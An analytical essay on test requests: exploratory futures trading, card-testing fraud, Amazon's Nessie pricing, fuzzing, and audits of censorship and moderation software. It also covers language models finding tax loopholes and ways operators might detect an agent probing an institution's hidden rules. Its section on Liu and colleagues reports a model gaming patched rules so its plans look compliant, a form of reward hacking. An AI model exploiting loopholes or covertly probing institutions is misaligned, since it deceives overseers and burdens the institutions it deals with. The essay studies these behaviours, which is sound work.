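Clark-Joseph uses an analogy to explain why a trader would pay for a test order instead of watching someone else's, even though every trader can see changes in the order book. A traffic light often turns green just as a car arrives, either because a sensor detected the car or because nearby lights release traffic at the right moment. A driver who has just pulled out of a parking space knows that the other lights didn't determine when she arrived, so she learns more about whether the light has a sensor than a pedestrian who sees the same change.

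Similarly, a trader who places an order as a test knows that no news prompted it. An onlooker has to allow for the possibility that the sender was reacting to news, which would also have led other traders to withdraw their offers. Let ρ be the probability of this. If the offers shrink after someone else's order, the onlooker's estimate that supply is giving way rises from u to

u / (u + ρ(1 − u)).

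With u at 0.4 and ρ at 0.5, that is 57%. Trading is profitable only above 60% in this example, so the onlooker still does not trade. The sender of a test, by contrast, knows the state for certain.

Clark-Joseph could therefore test the model by checking whether the market's response to a trader's small orders helped explain that trader's later profits, but not anyone else's.

### Eight traders out of thirty

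The public data feed for this market is anonymous, so an outsider can't tell which orders come from the same trader. Clark-Joseph had access to confidential records at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of these markets. The records label every message with an account and cover 32 trading days between September and November 2010, with about five million messages a day.

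He classified 30 of the 41,778 accounts as high-frequency traders, based on their heavy trading and small changes in holdings. These 30 took part in 46.7% of trading by volume. To measure the profit on an aggressive order, he recorded how far the price moved in the order's favour over the next 50 aggressive orders. A high-frequency trader needed a favourable movement of about $6.35 to $6.41 per contract to cover fees and half the gap between buying and selling prices.

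Nine of the 30 accounts met that requirement. Eight remained after Clark-Joseph also required them to outperform ordinary traders active in the same 90-second periods. Their aggressive orders earned an average of $7.65 per contract before these costs, compared with $5.67 for the other 22 and $3.19 for everyone else. The share of eight in 30 isn't an estimate of how common testing is, because he set his cutoffs so that every group would have at least eight accounts, the minimum for reporting results under confidentiality rules. He reports that his main results don't depend on the exact cutoffs.

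All eight traders lost money on their smallest aggressive orders, those for up to 20 contracts. These made up 61% of their aggressive orders but under 5% of the contracts they traded aggressively. On average, each trader lost about $7,150 a day on these small orders, or 7.2% of its daily profit.

Clark-Joseph then tested the prediction about later profits. After each small order, he noted whether the waiting orders had shifted in favour of a further trade. He first used the response to anyone's most recent small order to explain profits on larger orders. He then added the response to the most recent small order from one of the eight traders, and measured how much more of the profits this explained for that trader and for everyone else.

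| Largest order counted as small (contracts) | Earned on small orders, per contract before costs | Extra profit explained, same trader | Extra profit explained, all other traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.84 | 0.18 cents | 0.03 cents |
| 5 | $4.23 | 0.66 cents | 0.08 cents |
| 10 | $3.49 | 0.40 cents | 0.07 cents |
| 15 | $3.85 | 0.53 cents | 0.10 cents |
| 20 | $4.14 | 0.62 cents | 0.11 cents |

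The response explained about five to eight times as much for the trader who had sent the small order as for everyone else. The effect for the others wasn't quite zero, perhaps because some accounts belong to the same firm and some rivals can guess what the eight traders are doing. When Clark-Joseph compared each of the eight only with the other high-frequency traders, the difference was still significant except when he counted only one-contract orders as small.

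The eight also seem to have acted on what they learned. When the price change predictable from public information was the same, they placed orders 12% to 16% larger after a favourable response to their own last small order than after an unfavourable one.

### Why this looks like probing

The eight traders' losses on small orders are odd only because these traders could pick profitable moments for their large orders and still placed thousands of small ones that lost money. Ordinary traders lost money on both small and larger orders, so losses on small orders wouldn't be enough evidence of testing by themselves.

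To test whether traders accepted these losses to get rid of unwanted contracts, Clark-Joseph looked separately at orders that moved a trader further from its usual holdings, which can't have served that purpose. These orders made up more than half of the small orders and lost even more per contract. The check covers only holdings of the E-mini contract, so some small orders may have offset a position in another market. But it isn't clear why the response to such an order would predict the same trader's later profits better than it predicts other traders' profits.

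A link to later profits isn't enough on its own to show probing, because a trader can learn from any order. When Clark-Joseph raised the limit for a "small" order to between 25 and 90 contracts, the added orders were profitable on average, and the response to the sender's own orders explained more of its later profits than before. The trader may simply have learned from orders it would have placed anyway. The case for probing rests on the combined evidence that the original small orders lost money, that the trader's holdings don't explain the loss, and that the benefit came later and went almost entirely to the sender.

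The amounts in the table are much smaller than average earnings of $7.65 per contract. Measured this way, the extra profits covered only a third of the losses on one-contract orders, and about 4% to 11% of the losses under the wider definitions of "small". Clark-Joseph points out that this leaves out much of the benefit, because traders also learn from tests when not to place a large order, and orders that were never placed don't appear in the records. When he simulated trading strategies to include these avoided losses, the gains exceeded the cost of the small orders by about 15%, or by more than a third with a stricter rule for when to trade. But the simulated strategies used small orders from all eight traders, which no single trader could have identified, so a real trader's gains may have been smaller.

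The records also don't include the traders' code or instructions. Programmers may well have written the tests into the code, in which case the programs didn't come up with them on their own. The study is therefore good evidence that automated test orders can be profitable and that someone with the right records can find them, but not that a program will start testing without being told to.

Outsiders would struggle to repeat the analysis. In December 2012 the CFTC received a complaint that its economists had misused confidential trading data, and it shut down its independent research programme. By October 2013 it had released only three of 24 pending papers. A review by the CFTC Office of Inspector General (2014) found that using the data for research was lawful. It did not find enough evidence to conclude that anyone had broken the rules, but controls were too weak to rule it out. Themis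 Trading, a trading firm critical of high-frequency trading, attributed the complaint to lawyers for CME, the exchange that runs the E-mini market. The firm also listed *Exploratory Trading* among the best research on high-frequency trading.

### An algorithm that explores by design

When designers publish an algorithm, readers can see directly whether it explores. *Adaptive Execution* (Park and Van Roy, 2012) presents one that does, for a trader who doesn't know how much its own orders move the price. Large orders push the price against the trader, who can measure this effect only by trading.

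The simplest approach is to re-estimate the effect after every trade and act as if the latest estimate were correct. The trader often learns enough this way, because its changing forecasts make it trade varying amounts anyway. But if it overestimates the effect, it trades less, so it gets weaker evidence and may take a long time to discover the mistake. This resembles the turn-off phenomenon in control theory.

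Park and Van Roy's algorithm pulls its estimates towards zero, so it tends to underestimate the effect and place larger orders, which reveal more. It also updates an estimate only when it has collected enough evidence. They prove that its expected loss relative to a trader who knew the true effect from the start grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of time.

In 600 simulated runs of about 38 trading days each, the algorithm lost less than the simple approach, and it beat a general-purpose method that explores more aggressively by an even larger margin. Ordinary trading already provided much of the information, so most of that method's extra exploration was wasted. Similarly, a purchasing agent whose factory needs a different quantity every month would gain less from test orders than one that always needs the same amount.

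Park and Van Roy's algorithm makes its ordinary orders somewhat larger than they would otherwise be, and never sends an order purely as a test. The operator could see this in the code and change the setting that controls it, but other market participants would see only a trader that trades a little more.

### Small payments that test stolen cards

Criminals use test requests on a much larger scale to find out which stolen payment cards still work. They make small payments on a seller's website, where cardholders are less likely to notice and report them. According to Stripe's *What is card-testing fraud?*, a card that works becomes far more valuable because they can use it for larger purchases or sell its details. Some criminals only save the card to an account instead of making a payment, because this check often doesn't appear on the cardholder's statement, as Stripe's *Protect yourself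 from card testing* explains.

At the peak of a wave of testing attacks between February and August 2022, Stripe blocked more than 20 million attempts a day. In Stripe's *The 2025 state of AI and fraud report* (2025), a quarter of the testing attacks Stripe blocked involved more than a million attempted transactions against a single business. According to Visa figures relayed by Chargeflow, which sells fraud protection, such attempts on Visa's network rose by 22% from the first half of 2024 to the second. Visa estimated that they led to about $1.1 billion of fraud in one year. Its monitoring programme is triggered by 300,000 suspect transactions combined with a ratio of 20%. These figures cover only detected attempts, so they don't show how many tests went unnoticed.

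Card testing takes so many transactions because testing one card gives little information about the next. A criminal with a million card numbers needs about a million tests, whereas a customer looking for a supplier's threshold can rule out half the remaining range with each order. High volume is therefore an obvious warning sign of card testing, but it isn't sufficient, because Stripe also has to work out whether a rush of payments comes from card testing or from something innocent such as a marketing campaign, according to American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam*. A monitor that looks only for hundreds of thousands of transactions would also miss a purchasing agent that needs just ten orders to find a threshold.

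Payment companies have begun to apply these checks to purchases by AI agents. Stripe's *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent pay with a buyer's saved card without seeing the card's details. The system can also pass on risk signals, including the likelihood that a payment is a card test.

### Amazon's Project Nessie

In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and 17 states sued Amazon, partly over a pricing algorithm with the internal code name Project Nessie. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that, according to the complaint, Amazon started trials of the algorithm in 2010 to find out whether competing websites followed its prices, and to charge more for products where they probably did.

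According to the complaint, as quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *FTC lawsuit makes new claims against Amazon*, Amazon's Nessie algorithm picked products for which it predicted that other shops would follow a price rise, raised the price, and kept it there if they did. Amazon's usual practice, according to passages of the complaint published by GeekWire, is never to change a price first and to copy rivals' changes to the penny. The FTC says that Amazon activated Nessie at least eight times between 2015 and 2019 and made more than $1 billion in excess profit from it. In 2018 alone, shoppers viewed items priced by the algorithm more than 400 million times.

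Amazon says the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie. Its spokesperson, Tim Doyle, told Fortune (2023) that the tool was meant to stop the company's price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. He said it ran for a few years on some products, didn't work as intended, and was scrapped several years earlier. The FTC says that Amazon has called the algorithm "currently paused" and that it considered experiments in 2020 and 2021 to make it more effective.

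The two sides disagree mainly about purpose, and the price changes alone might not be enough to determine it. If two shops automatically copy each other's price cuts, one can stop prices from falling further by raising its own and checking whether the other follows. A shop that wanted to raise prices across the market could do the same. The profit figures and dates are the FTC's allegations, not a court's findings.

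### A market's state and an institution's rule

The eight futures traders were learning about a temporary state of the market. Whether supply would give way at a particular moment depended on the choices of many traders, and that could change before the next order arrived. The bolt supplier's threshold θ, by contrast, is a rule that someone set, and it may stay the same for a year. If the FTC is right, Nessie is closer to the supplier's case, because Amazon was learning how other shops' pricing responded to its own.

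Information about a market's state loses value quickly. Clark-Joseph extends his model by adding a probability τ that the state is redrawn between the test and the larger order. In the example above, the expected gain from testing is 7.4 ticks if the state can't change, but only 1.4 ticks if τ is 0.5. A trader therefore has to keep testing, which gave Clark-Joseph enough small orders to find a statistical pattern. An agent that has found θ can stop testing until it suspects a change, so the supplier may have only ten unusual orders to examine.

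Those orders may not lose money, either. If the furniture maker's agent orders 5,500 bolts instead of 4,800, the company will eventually use the extra bolts, so there could be almost none of the loss that exposed the futures traders.

The E-mini market is also anonymous, so other traders can't single out a sender and treat its next order differently. A supplier knows its customers by name and can start checking one customer's orders by hand, which makes testing riskier for the agent. The supplier also already has the kind of account-labelled records that Clark-Joseph had to get from a regulator.

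## How far do the comparisons with fuzzing and content moderation hold?

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many automatically varied inputs and watching for unusual behaviour. It is a good model of how an agent could discover rules that it didn't know an institution had, but it assumes that the target keeps no record of earlier inputs and never changes in response to them. Content moderation, in which an online platform decides which posts to publish, is closer to dealing with a bank or a public office, because people make some of the decisions and the rules can change while an outsider is studying them.

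### From line noise to guided search

In the 1950s, programmers sometimes tested programs by feeding them discarded punch cards, according to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026). The word "fuzz" came decades later, after a computer scientist worked from home over a phone line during a storm. The rain added stray characters to his commands. He expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed basic programs.

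Miller and two colleagues turned the accident into an experiment. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes a program called fuzz that produced streams of random characters. The researchers fed these to 88 standard programs on several versions of UNIX. On each version where they tested many of the programs, about 25% to 33% crashed or stopped responding.

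Crashes are easy to recognise, so nobody had to judge whether a program's output was correct. The researchers also saved the inputs that caused crashes, and could reproduce a random stream by rerunning the generator from the same starting number.

Later studies found fewer failures in the basic programs, but not in all software. In *fuzz revisited* (1995), Miller, Koski and colleagues found that the systems they could compare had become noticeably more reliable, and they could not crash any of the network services they tried. *Fuzz MacOS* reports crashes in only 7% of command-line programs on Apple's system, but 22 of 30 programs with graphical interfaces crashed or hung.

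Random input rarely gets past a program's first checks. Suppose a program ignores any file that doesn't begin with the letters FORM. Each character can take 256 values, so a random file passes about once in 4.3 billion tries. Modern fuzzers get around this by tracking which parts of the program's code each input reaches, known as its coverage. If the program checks the letters one at a time, a file that begins with F reaches more code than one that doesn't. The fuzzer keeps that file and varies the next character. Each letter then takes about 256 tries on average, or roughly 1,000 for all four.

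*On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025) sets out the loop:

1. Pick an input from the saved collection.
2. Mutate it, for example by swapping two blocks or inserting a word from a dictionary.
3. Run the program on the result.
4. If the program crashes, set the input aside for a person to inspect. If the input reaches new code, add it to the collection.
5. Repeat.

Fuzzers also have to decide how much effort to spend on each saved input. American Fuzzy Lop, a fuzzer that *Smart Greybox Fuzzing* (2018) calls well known and very successful, favours inputs that are small and run quickly.

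### The same loop at a grants office

Each part of the loop has a counterpart when an agent deals with an institution, such as the grants office that handles a charity's travel claims.

| Fuzzing a program | Probing a grants office |
|---|---|
| Saved inputs | Past claims and replies in the agent's memory |
| Mutation | A changed amount, date or level of detail |
| Running the program | Submitting the claim |
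| New coverage | A new kind of reply or reason for refusal |
| Crash | An approval or error that the office didn't intend |

Suppose the office pays a claim for £300 but returns one for £800 because it needs a manager's signature. The agent hasn't seen that reason before, so it keeps the second claim as a starting point. It adds the signature, and the office now asks for a second hotel quote. The agent wasn't looking for this hotel rule and could find it only by satisfying the signature rule first.

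Halving a range works only if the agent already knows which number matters. The fuzzing loop works without that knowledge, so an agent could use it to find out which rules exist and then halve ranges to locate each threshold. The odd values that agents entered in the state field of a US government website in June 2026 look like fuzzing mutations, although their purpose is unclear.

The comparison with fuzzing is weakest for coverage. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which code ran even when the program's output doesn't change, whereas the agent sees only the office's reply. If the office answers every failed claim with "application unsuccessful", the agent can't tell a claim that failed the fifth check from one that failed the first. It has no sign that it is getting closer, like a fuzzer that has to guess all four letters at once.

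### Where an institution differs from a program

A fuzzer can restart a program between inputs so that one doesn't affect the next. The charity's agent can't reset the grants office, where a clerk who has just returned one claim may read the next more carefully. It also can't repeat a claim to check whether the reply was a fluke, because the office may treat the repeat as a duplicate.

Requests to an institution use up money and staff time, as the bolt orders did, and successful ones also have legal effect. An approved building plan, for example, allows someone to build. The agent may be able to cancel afterwards, but the cancellation will be on file, and staff may wonder about it.

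Most mutations would also be improper. A fuzzer can put any value in any field, but an agent can honestly vary only what its operator is free to choose, such as when to submit a claim and how much detail to include.

Fuzzing also relies on a huge number of failed attempts. The 1,000 tries needed to find four letters would take almost 20 years at one claim a week. To be practical, an agent would have to rely less on random changes and more on clues such as the form's field labels, much as an experienced applicant does.

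Finally, the agent may not recognise what it has found. A crash is unmistakable, but an approval the office never meant to give looks like any other approval. Someone has to compare the result with the purpose of the rule to tell the difference.

### Searching the rules without sending requests

Anyone who has the text of a rule can look for its weak points offline, without burdening the institution. Researchers have mostly tried this with tax law, which is public, complicated and expensive to get wrong.

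*Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) describes STEALTH, a system from MIT and the research organisation MITRE. It represents taxpayers, partnerships and their assets as a network, and part of US partnership tax law as a set of decision rules. An evolutionary algorithm varies sequences of transactions, keeps those that score best and varies them again, much as a fuzzer does with its saved inputs.

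The difference from fuzzing is that the audit rules evolve too. If a scheme creates a deductible loss of d and the auditors' score sheet gives it a score of s, between 0 and 1, the scheme earns

d(1 − s),

and the score sheet earns the negative of that amount. Suppose a scheme creates a loss of 100 and has an audit score of 0.2, so it earns 80. A revised sheet raises its audit score to 0.9, which cuts its earnings to 10. A smaller scheme with a loss of 60 and an audit score of 0.1 now earns 54 and takes over, until the auditors revise the sheet again. Hemberg and colleagues found this kind of back-and-forth in their experiments, which used one known type of scheme and no taxpayer data.

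They also give the real example of a tax shelter called BOSS. After US auditors changed their procedures to catch it, a variant known as "Son of BOSS" appeared that the new procedures didn't detect.

STEALTH's designers had to translate the law into code by hand. Language models might help with this. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) proposes converting legal text into a formal language that a planning program can search. It also cites a 2024 paper by Padhye that treats tax compliance as a software testing problem, which makes the comparison with fuzzing almost literal.

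Other researchers have asked language models to find the weaknesses directly. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) wrote out 36 known US strategies for minimising tax. They gave two models the relevant law, the starting facts and the goal of each strategy, and a tax expert graded the models' proposals. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working strategy in 11 of the 36 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in seven. One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new.

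Models were worse at recognising failure. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each known strategy so that the strategy could not work, and asked newer models whether it was still legally viable. Claude Sonnet 4 answered yes in 20 of 36 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14 and o3 in 12. If a search doesn't separate working schemes from broken ones, experts have to check a long list of results. The researchers published only five of the strategies, though they shared all 36 with the US tax agency.

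Two other studies also found that models had trouble spotting flaws on their own. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), step-by-step prompting helped GPT-4o when researchers pointed it to a known inconsistency in the tax code, but the model struggled to find it without expert guidance. In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) had lawyers plant serious flaws in real legislation. The best of six models found 10% of them, with a wide margin of error.

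Newer models have replaced all of these, so their scores are weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026. *Legal Zero-Days* makes a more lasting point, that law has no automated testing and takes a long time to repair. In 2017, Australia discovered that some members of parliament were ineligible because they held a second citizenship, and the resulting disruption lasted about 18 months.

### Training a model against rules that get patched

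The most recent experiment combines offline search with an institution that responds. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real regulations, but left out later amendments that had closed known loopholes. They gave the model Qwen3-30B-A3B the rules and told it how its results would be scored, but didn't ask it to look for loopholes. The model wrote plans to score as highly as possible, and the researchers trained it on its scores. Each time it exploited a loophole, they added a patch to the rules.

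The trained model's plans exploited the loopholes behind 61.25% of the missing amendments. The same model without that training reached 53.75% when it wrote an equal number of plans in one go, so the result is not strong evidence that training teaches a model to find loopholes. The loopholes were already public, so the model may have read about many of them.

Training directly on the 40 invented rule systems gave no advantage over the best method without training. But a model trained only on the real regulations scored more than 15 points higher on the invented systems than a model trained on those systems, so it seems to have learned something general about how rules fail.

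The patches had limited success. When Liu and colleagues extended the training to 100 rounds in five of the systems, the model kept finding loopholes. Its later plans often used the same trick but followed the wording of the patches more closely, so they looked more compliant. Making penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the model's first success but hardly reduced the number of loopholes it found. When the researchers asked the model to review its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes.

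Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulated the institution and scored the plans. The experiment therefore shows how well a model can exploit written rules, but not how officials would react to its requests.

Offline search also can't reveal what isn't in the text, so the furniture maker's agent can't use it to find the bolt supplier's threshold θ. But it can reduce the number of requests an agent needs to send. If a grants office publishes its rules but not how strictly it applies them, an agent could compare hundreds of possible claims offline and submit only the most promising one, which would look ordinary to the office.

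### Twelve hundred posts to Chinese websites

Censorship in China let researchers study an institution that doesn't publish its rules and relies heavily on human judgement. King, Pan and Roberts (2014) tested two theories in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*. The first was that censors remove criticism of the government, and the second was that they remove posts about protests and other gatherings, whether the posts support the government or not.

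An earlier study covered more than 11 million posts on almost 1,400 websites, but only posts that had appeared online. Many sites automatically hold some posts for review before publication, so the researchers had to submit posts themselves to find out what happened to the held ones.

The researchers opened two accounts on each of 100 social media sites. Over 22 days in 2013, native Chinese speakers wrote 1,200 posts by hand about current events. The posts varied in whether they supported or criticised the government and whether they concerned protests or ordinary policy. The researchers assigned posts to accounts at random. They kept length similar and used the same keywords across the groups they compared, so that a difference in censorship would reflect the subject or opinion rather than the writing.

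Of the 100 sites, 66 held at least some posts for automatic review. The sites held 40% of all posts, and 63% of those never appeared. Posts about protest events were about 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other events. Whether a post supported or criticized the government made no clear difference.

King and colleagues then tested the limits of the rule by writing about a protest that had taken place only online and about street protests in Hong Kong, outside the mainland. Neither subject had a clear effect on censorship. This resembles the search for θ, except that they were looking for a boundary between kinds of event instead of a number.

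Automatic review followed a cruder rule. It held slightly more posts that supported the government than posts that criticised it, apparently because it relied on keywords. For example, posts praising a new anti-corruption policy used the word "corruption" more often than posts attacking the policy. Human censors later corrected many of these mistakes. A tester who looked only at which posts the software held would have misjudged what the government wanted to remove.

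The researchers also set up their own social media site, open only to their team. They rented a server in China and installed the forum software that existing sites used. The software could hold posts based on keywords, the user's internet address, the time of day or the user's earlier posts. The supplier's support staff explained how to satisfy the government and recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this, King and colleagues estimated that social media companies employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors.

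Running a site also let them check some of their inferences. They had used the test posts to infer which keywords probably triggered automatic review, and later obtained a keyword list that a software provider gave its clients. The list dated from April 2013 and included every keyword they had linked to events before then. Outsiders who infer a rule from replies can rarely check it against the actual rule.

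A fuzzer chooses each input based on earlier results, whereas these researchers fixed the comparisons in advance and assigned posts at random. Their approach suits a rule that people apply, because two censors may treat the same post differently. It can show how much a post's subject changes the chance of removal, but it takes many posts. As far as the researchers know, nobody noticed the experiment, perhaps because each account sent only two posts per round and the posts resembled what other people were writing.

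### Five million queries to moderation software

Many platforms score posts with automated services, which behave much more like the programs that fuzzers test. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Microsoft charged 40 cents per 1,000 queries, while OpenAI's and Jigsaw's services were free. The main obstacle was Jigsaw's limit of one query a second.

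In one experiment, the researchers changed a single word that identified a group and compared the scores. If a harmless sentence scored higher with "gay" than with the word for the majority group, the word must have raised the score. In another, they hid words to see how each affected the result. For two of the services, this took two weeks of continuous requests.

The services relied heavily on words for groups of people. In one set of 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them hateful, Google's service flagged 385. The services also often missed hateful posts without obvious keywords. On a dataset of indirect hate speech, Jigsaw's service missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences, though it wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones.

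Hartmann and colleagues repeated the first two experiments a few months later and got consistent results. These services therefore had most of what a fuzzer needs: cheap queries, stable behaviour and no sign of changing in response to the tester. They also return a numerical score, which is more informative than a yes or no.

A user of a platform learns much less, because they see only whether the post appeared. The platform decides what score is high enough to act on, and may send borderline posts to a human reviewer. But someone who can directly query the commercial service that produces the scores can study part of the platform's decision rule without sending the platform anything. King and colleagues did something similar when they installed the censorship software on their own site. An institution that buys a standard product shares part of its decision rule with every other customer,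 and in some cases with the public.

### Rules and users that change

Moderation rules can change because of events unrelated to the tester. In the Chinese study, the keywords missing from the April 2013 list related to events that happened after that date. Under the theory that the experiment supported, censors first notice a surge of posts on a subject and then decide whether to remove the whole surge, so whether one post is removed depends partly on what many other people are writing. If an agent sent one version of a post on Monday and another on Thursday, it might attribute a different result to the wording when the cause was a change in the news.

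Censors can also leave a rule vague on purpose. King and colleagues found that smaller sites were very unsure what the government required, and suggest that this uncertainty may sometimes be a means of control, because people are more cautious when they don't know exactly what is forbidden. That works on people who are afraid of breaking the rule. An agent that treats a refusal as a minor setback might respond to the same vagueness by testing more.

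People whose posts are removed also adapt, but they don't always try again. Hartmann and colleagues cite research which found that some users whose posts about disability were wrongly removed began to censor themselves or became less active on the platform. Innocent users have good reason to adapt. In a dataset of short posts collected to study hate speech, all five services flagged more than 40% of the harmless ones. The share would probably be lower for everyday posts, which contain fewer difficult cases.

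Suppose a member of a support group for gay teenagers writes a message that the platform's software holds because of the word "gay". She replaces the word and posts the message again. To the platform, this looks the same as one step of a fuzzing loop: an input, a refusal, a small change and a new result. Hartmann and colleagues audited software, not users, so they give no figure for how many people do this.

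Offices that explain their refusals should routinely expect to receive the same request again with one detail changed. For example, when a grants office returns a claim because a receipt is missing, it is asking the charity to resubmit the claim with the receipt.

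## What separates a test request from ordinary variation in a task?

A charity that resubmits a claim with one detail changed might be testing the grants office, or it might just be adding the receipt the office asked for. Three criteria could distinguish a test from an ordinary request. A request meets the purpose criterion if the sender chose it to learn from the reply. It meets the counterfactual criterion if the sender would not have sent it if the reply were going to be kept from both the sender and its memory. A series of requests meets the pattern criterion if it looks like testing, for example because later requests depend on earlier replies or close in on a boundary. The criteria sometimes lead to different conclusions, and applying each one requires evidence that only some observers have.

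### Purpose

Cognitive scientists call an action taken in order to learn an epistemic action, and one that directly advances the task a pragmatic action. Kirsh and Maglio (1994) drew this distinction in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, a study of players of the video game Tetris, who sometimes turn or shift a falling piece to make the problem easier to solve. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) apply the distinction to language-model agents in *Before Agents Decide*. They treat probing as one kind of epistemic action, in which the agent creates a situation to see how a system responds. Looking up a supplier's published terms is a different kind, because the evidence already exists.

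One action can both advance a task and gather information. Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, argues that pragmatic and epistemic actions overlap so much that the distinction is doubtful. The definition of a test request allows for mixed motives, but when the furniture maker's agent needs 4,800 bolts and orders 5,500, someone still has to work out whether it ordered extra partly to learn something.

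*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test of what an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been just as happy with another action guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose the supplier promised that, if the agent ordered 4,800 bolts, it would also tell the agent how it would have treated an order for 5,500. If the agent then orders 4,800, it had wanted the larger order for the information. If it still orders 5,500, it had some other reason.

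An agent can also have two reasons for a request, each sufficient by itself. Suppose an order of 5,500 bolts qualifies for a discount, and either the discount or the information would justify the larger order. Promising the agent the information anyway would not change the order, because the agent still wants the discount. Ward and colleagues handle such cases by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that would change the choice if the agent could get them all another way. Here the set contains both the discount and the information, so the agent intended both. The order is a test by purpose but not by counterfactual, because the agent would have sent it for the discount alone.

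Ward and colleagues tried a behavioural version of their definition on GPT-4. They told the model to make a user say "banana", and it steered the conversation until the user mentioned a banana unprompted. In another conversation, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made the request look more dangerous, but a naive reading of the test would conclude that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. An operator who tells an agent the supplier's limit to see whether its orders change could make the same kind of mistake, because the extra information may affect the agent in other ways.

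The method also assumes an agent more consistent than current models are. Ward and colleagues prove that behaviour reveals intention if the agent always picks the best available action and changes its choice only when it strictly gains by doing so.

Reading an agent's logs is easier than running such tests, but Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan point out that an action's form does not show its purpose. They want logs to record the decision the agent faced, the evidence it had before and after acting, and what it expected to learn, none of which appears in an ordinary list of orders. Even a full record would partly be the agent's own account, and models' stated intentions to explore have matched their behaviour poorly.

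### Withholding the reply

The counterfactual criterion replaces the question of what the agent had in mind with an experiment. An agent ordering bolts should receive the supplier's reply and use it for the current order, but lose it before any later order. If it never received the reply, it wouldn't know whether the bolts were coming and would have little reason to order at all. The agent also has to expect the loss when it chooses the order, since deleting the reply afterwards can't change an order it has already sent.

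The lamp shop's agent has two orders to place. It does best to ask for 200 lamps first if it will remember the reply, and for 100 if it expects to forget. The agent asks for 200 only because it will remember the reply, so that request is a test. A factory that needs 7,300 bolts orders 7,300 either way, so its order isn't a test, even if the reply reveals just as much.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalises part of this idea. It calls an observation material if the best result the agent could achieve would be worse without it. The first reply is material to the lamp agent's second order, which earns 150 on average with the reply and 100 without. But the reply to an order the factory needed can also be material, so knowing that a reply is valuable doesn't explain why the agent sent the order. The paper analyses one decision at a time, whereas identifying a test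 involves two, because the experimenter removes the reply from the second decision and checks whether the first one changes.

The Horizon Task already applies a similar test to people, who choose between slot machines in games with either one free choice or six. *Random Exploration is Random* analyses data from 1,392 participants. On the first free choice, they picked the less familiar machine more often when they had more choices to come, and their choices were also more erratic. A standard model predicted 80.7% of first choices in the short games but only 73.2% in the long ones, and more flexible neural networks did not close the gap. Some exploration may therefore be random, with no particular choice made for what it would reveal. Similarly, an agent might vary its order sizes more when it expects to deal with a supplier again, and the extra variation would be detectable only across many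 runs.

AI agents are easier to study this way than people because an operator can restore an agent to its state before an order and run it again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) argues for this kind of intervention to find which step made an agent fail. It notes that when language models only read the transcript, the best method identifies the responsible step about 14% of the time. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from an agent's search results and reruns the agent from that point, with everything before it unchanged.

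An operator can test for probing more easily, because it only needs to see which order the agent chooses. It can stop each run before the order goes out, so it doesn't need the supplier's cooperation or a simulation of the supplier's reply.

A single pair of runs proves little, though, because the same agent may choose differently each time. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore reruns the agent five times with a changed action and, as a placebo, five times with the original one. In *ReplayLens*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) subtract the disagreement within each condition from the disagreement between conditions. Suppose an agent with memory orders 5,500 bolts in both runs, while without memory it orders 4,800 in one run and 5,500 in the other. Half of the four comparisons between conditions disagree. The average disagreement within conditions is also one half, because the two runs with memory agree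 and the two without it don't. The difference is zero, so these four runs are no evidence of a test.

Xu and colleagues tested whether agents rely on recorded results. GPT-6 Astra chose among four strategies after reading a log of how each had performed. Swapping scores between strategies strongly changed its choices (0.81 on the corrected scale), while moving intact records to other places in the log had no effect. When Astra planned a series of experiments, swapped scores lowered its final result from 0.618 to 0.359, even though it had run three new experiments of its own. An operator could run the same kind of test on a purchasing agent by swapping the replies "confirmed" and "reviewed" in a copy of its memory. This would show whether past replies shape the agent's next order, but not whether it placed an earlier order to see what reply it would get.

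### Five halving steps

A supplier can't rerun its customer's agent. It sees only the orders and its own replies, so it has to look for a pattern in them.

In the halving search for a limit θ of 6,200 units, the first five orders leave θ between 5,938 and 6,250, about 1/32 of the original range. Each order after the first falls inside the range that the earlier replies left open, and so does the sixth, for 6,094. If orders two to six were instead independent and spread evenly between 0 and 10,000, the chance that they would all land in those successive ranges would be

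1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/16 × 1/32 = 1/32,768.

That figure applies to the particular ranges that halving produces. A supplier that asked only whether each new order fell between its largest confirmed order and its smallest reviewed one would raise far more false alarms, because random orders narrow the range less quickly and leave more room for the next. If θ could be anywhere in the range, the chance that random orders two to six would all pass this looser check is

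2/3 × 2/4 × 2/5 × 2/6 × 2/7,

or about 1 in 79. Real orders also cluster around what a factory usually needs, so a factory that happens to need about 6,000 bolts a month could produce a suspicious-looking series much more often than either figure suggests.

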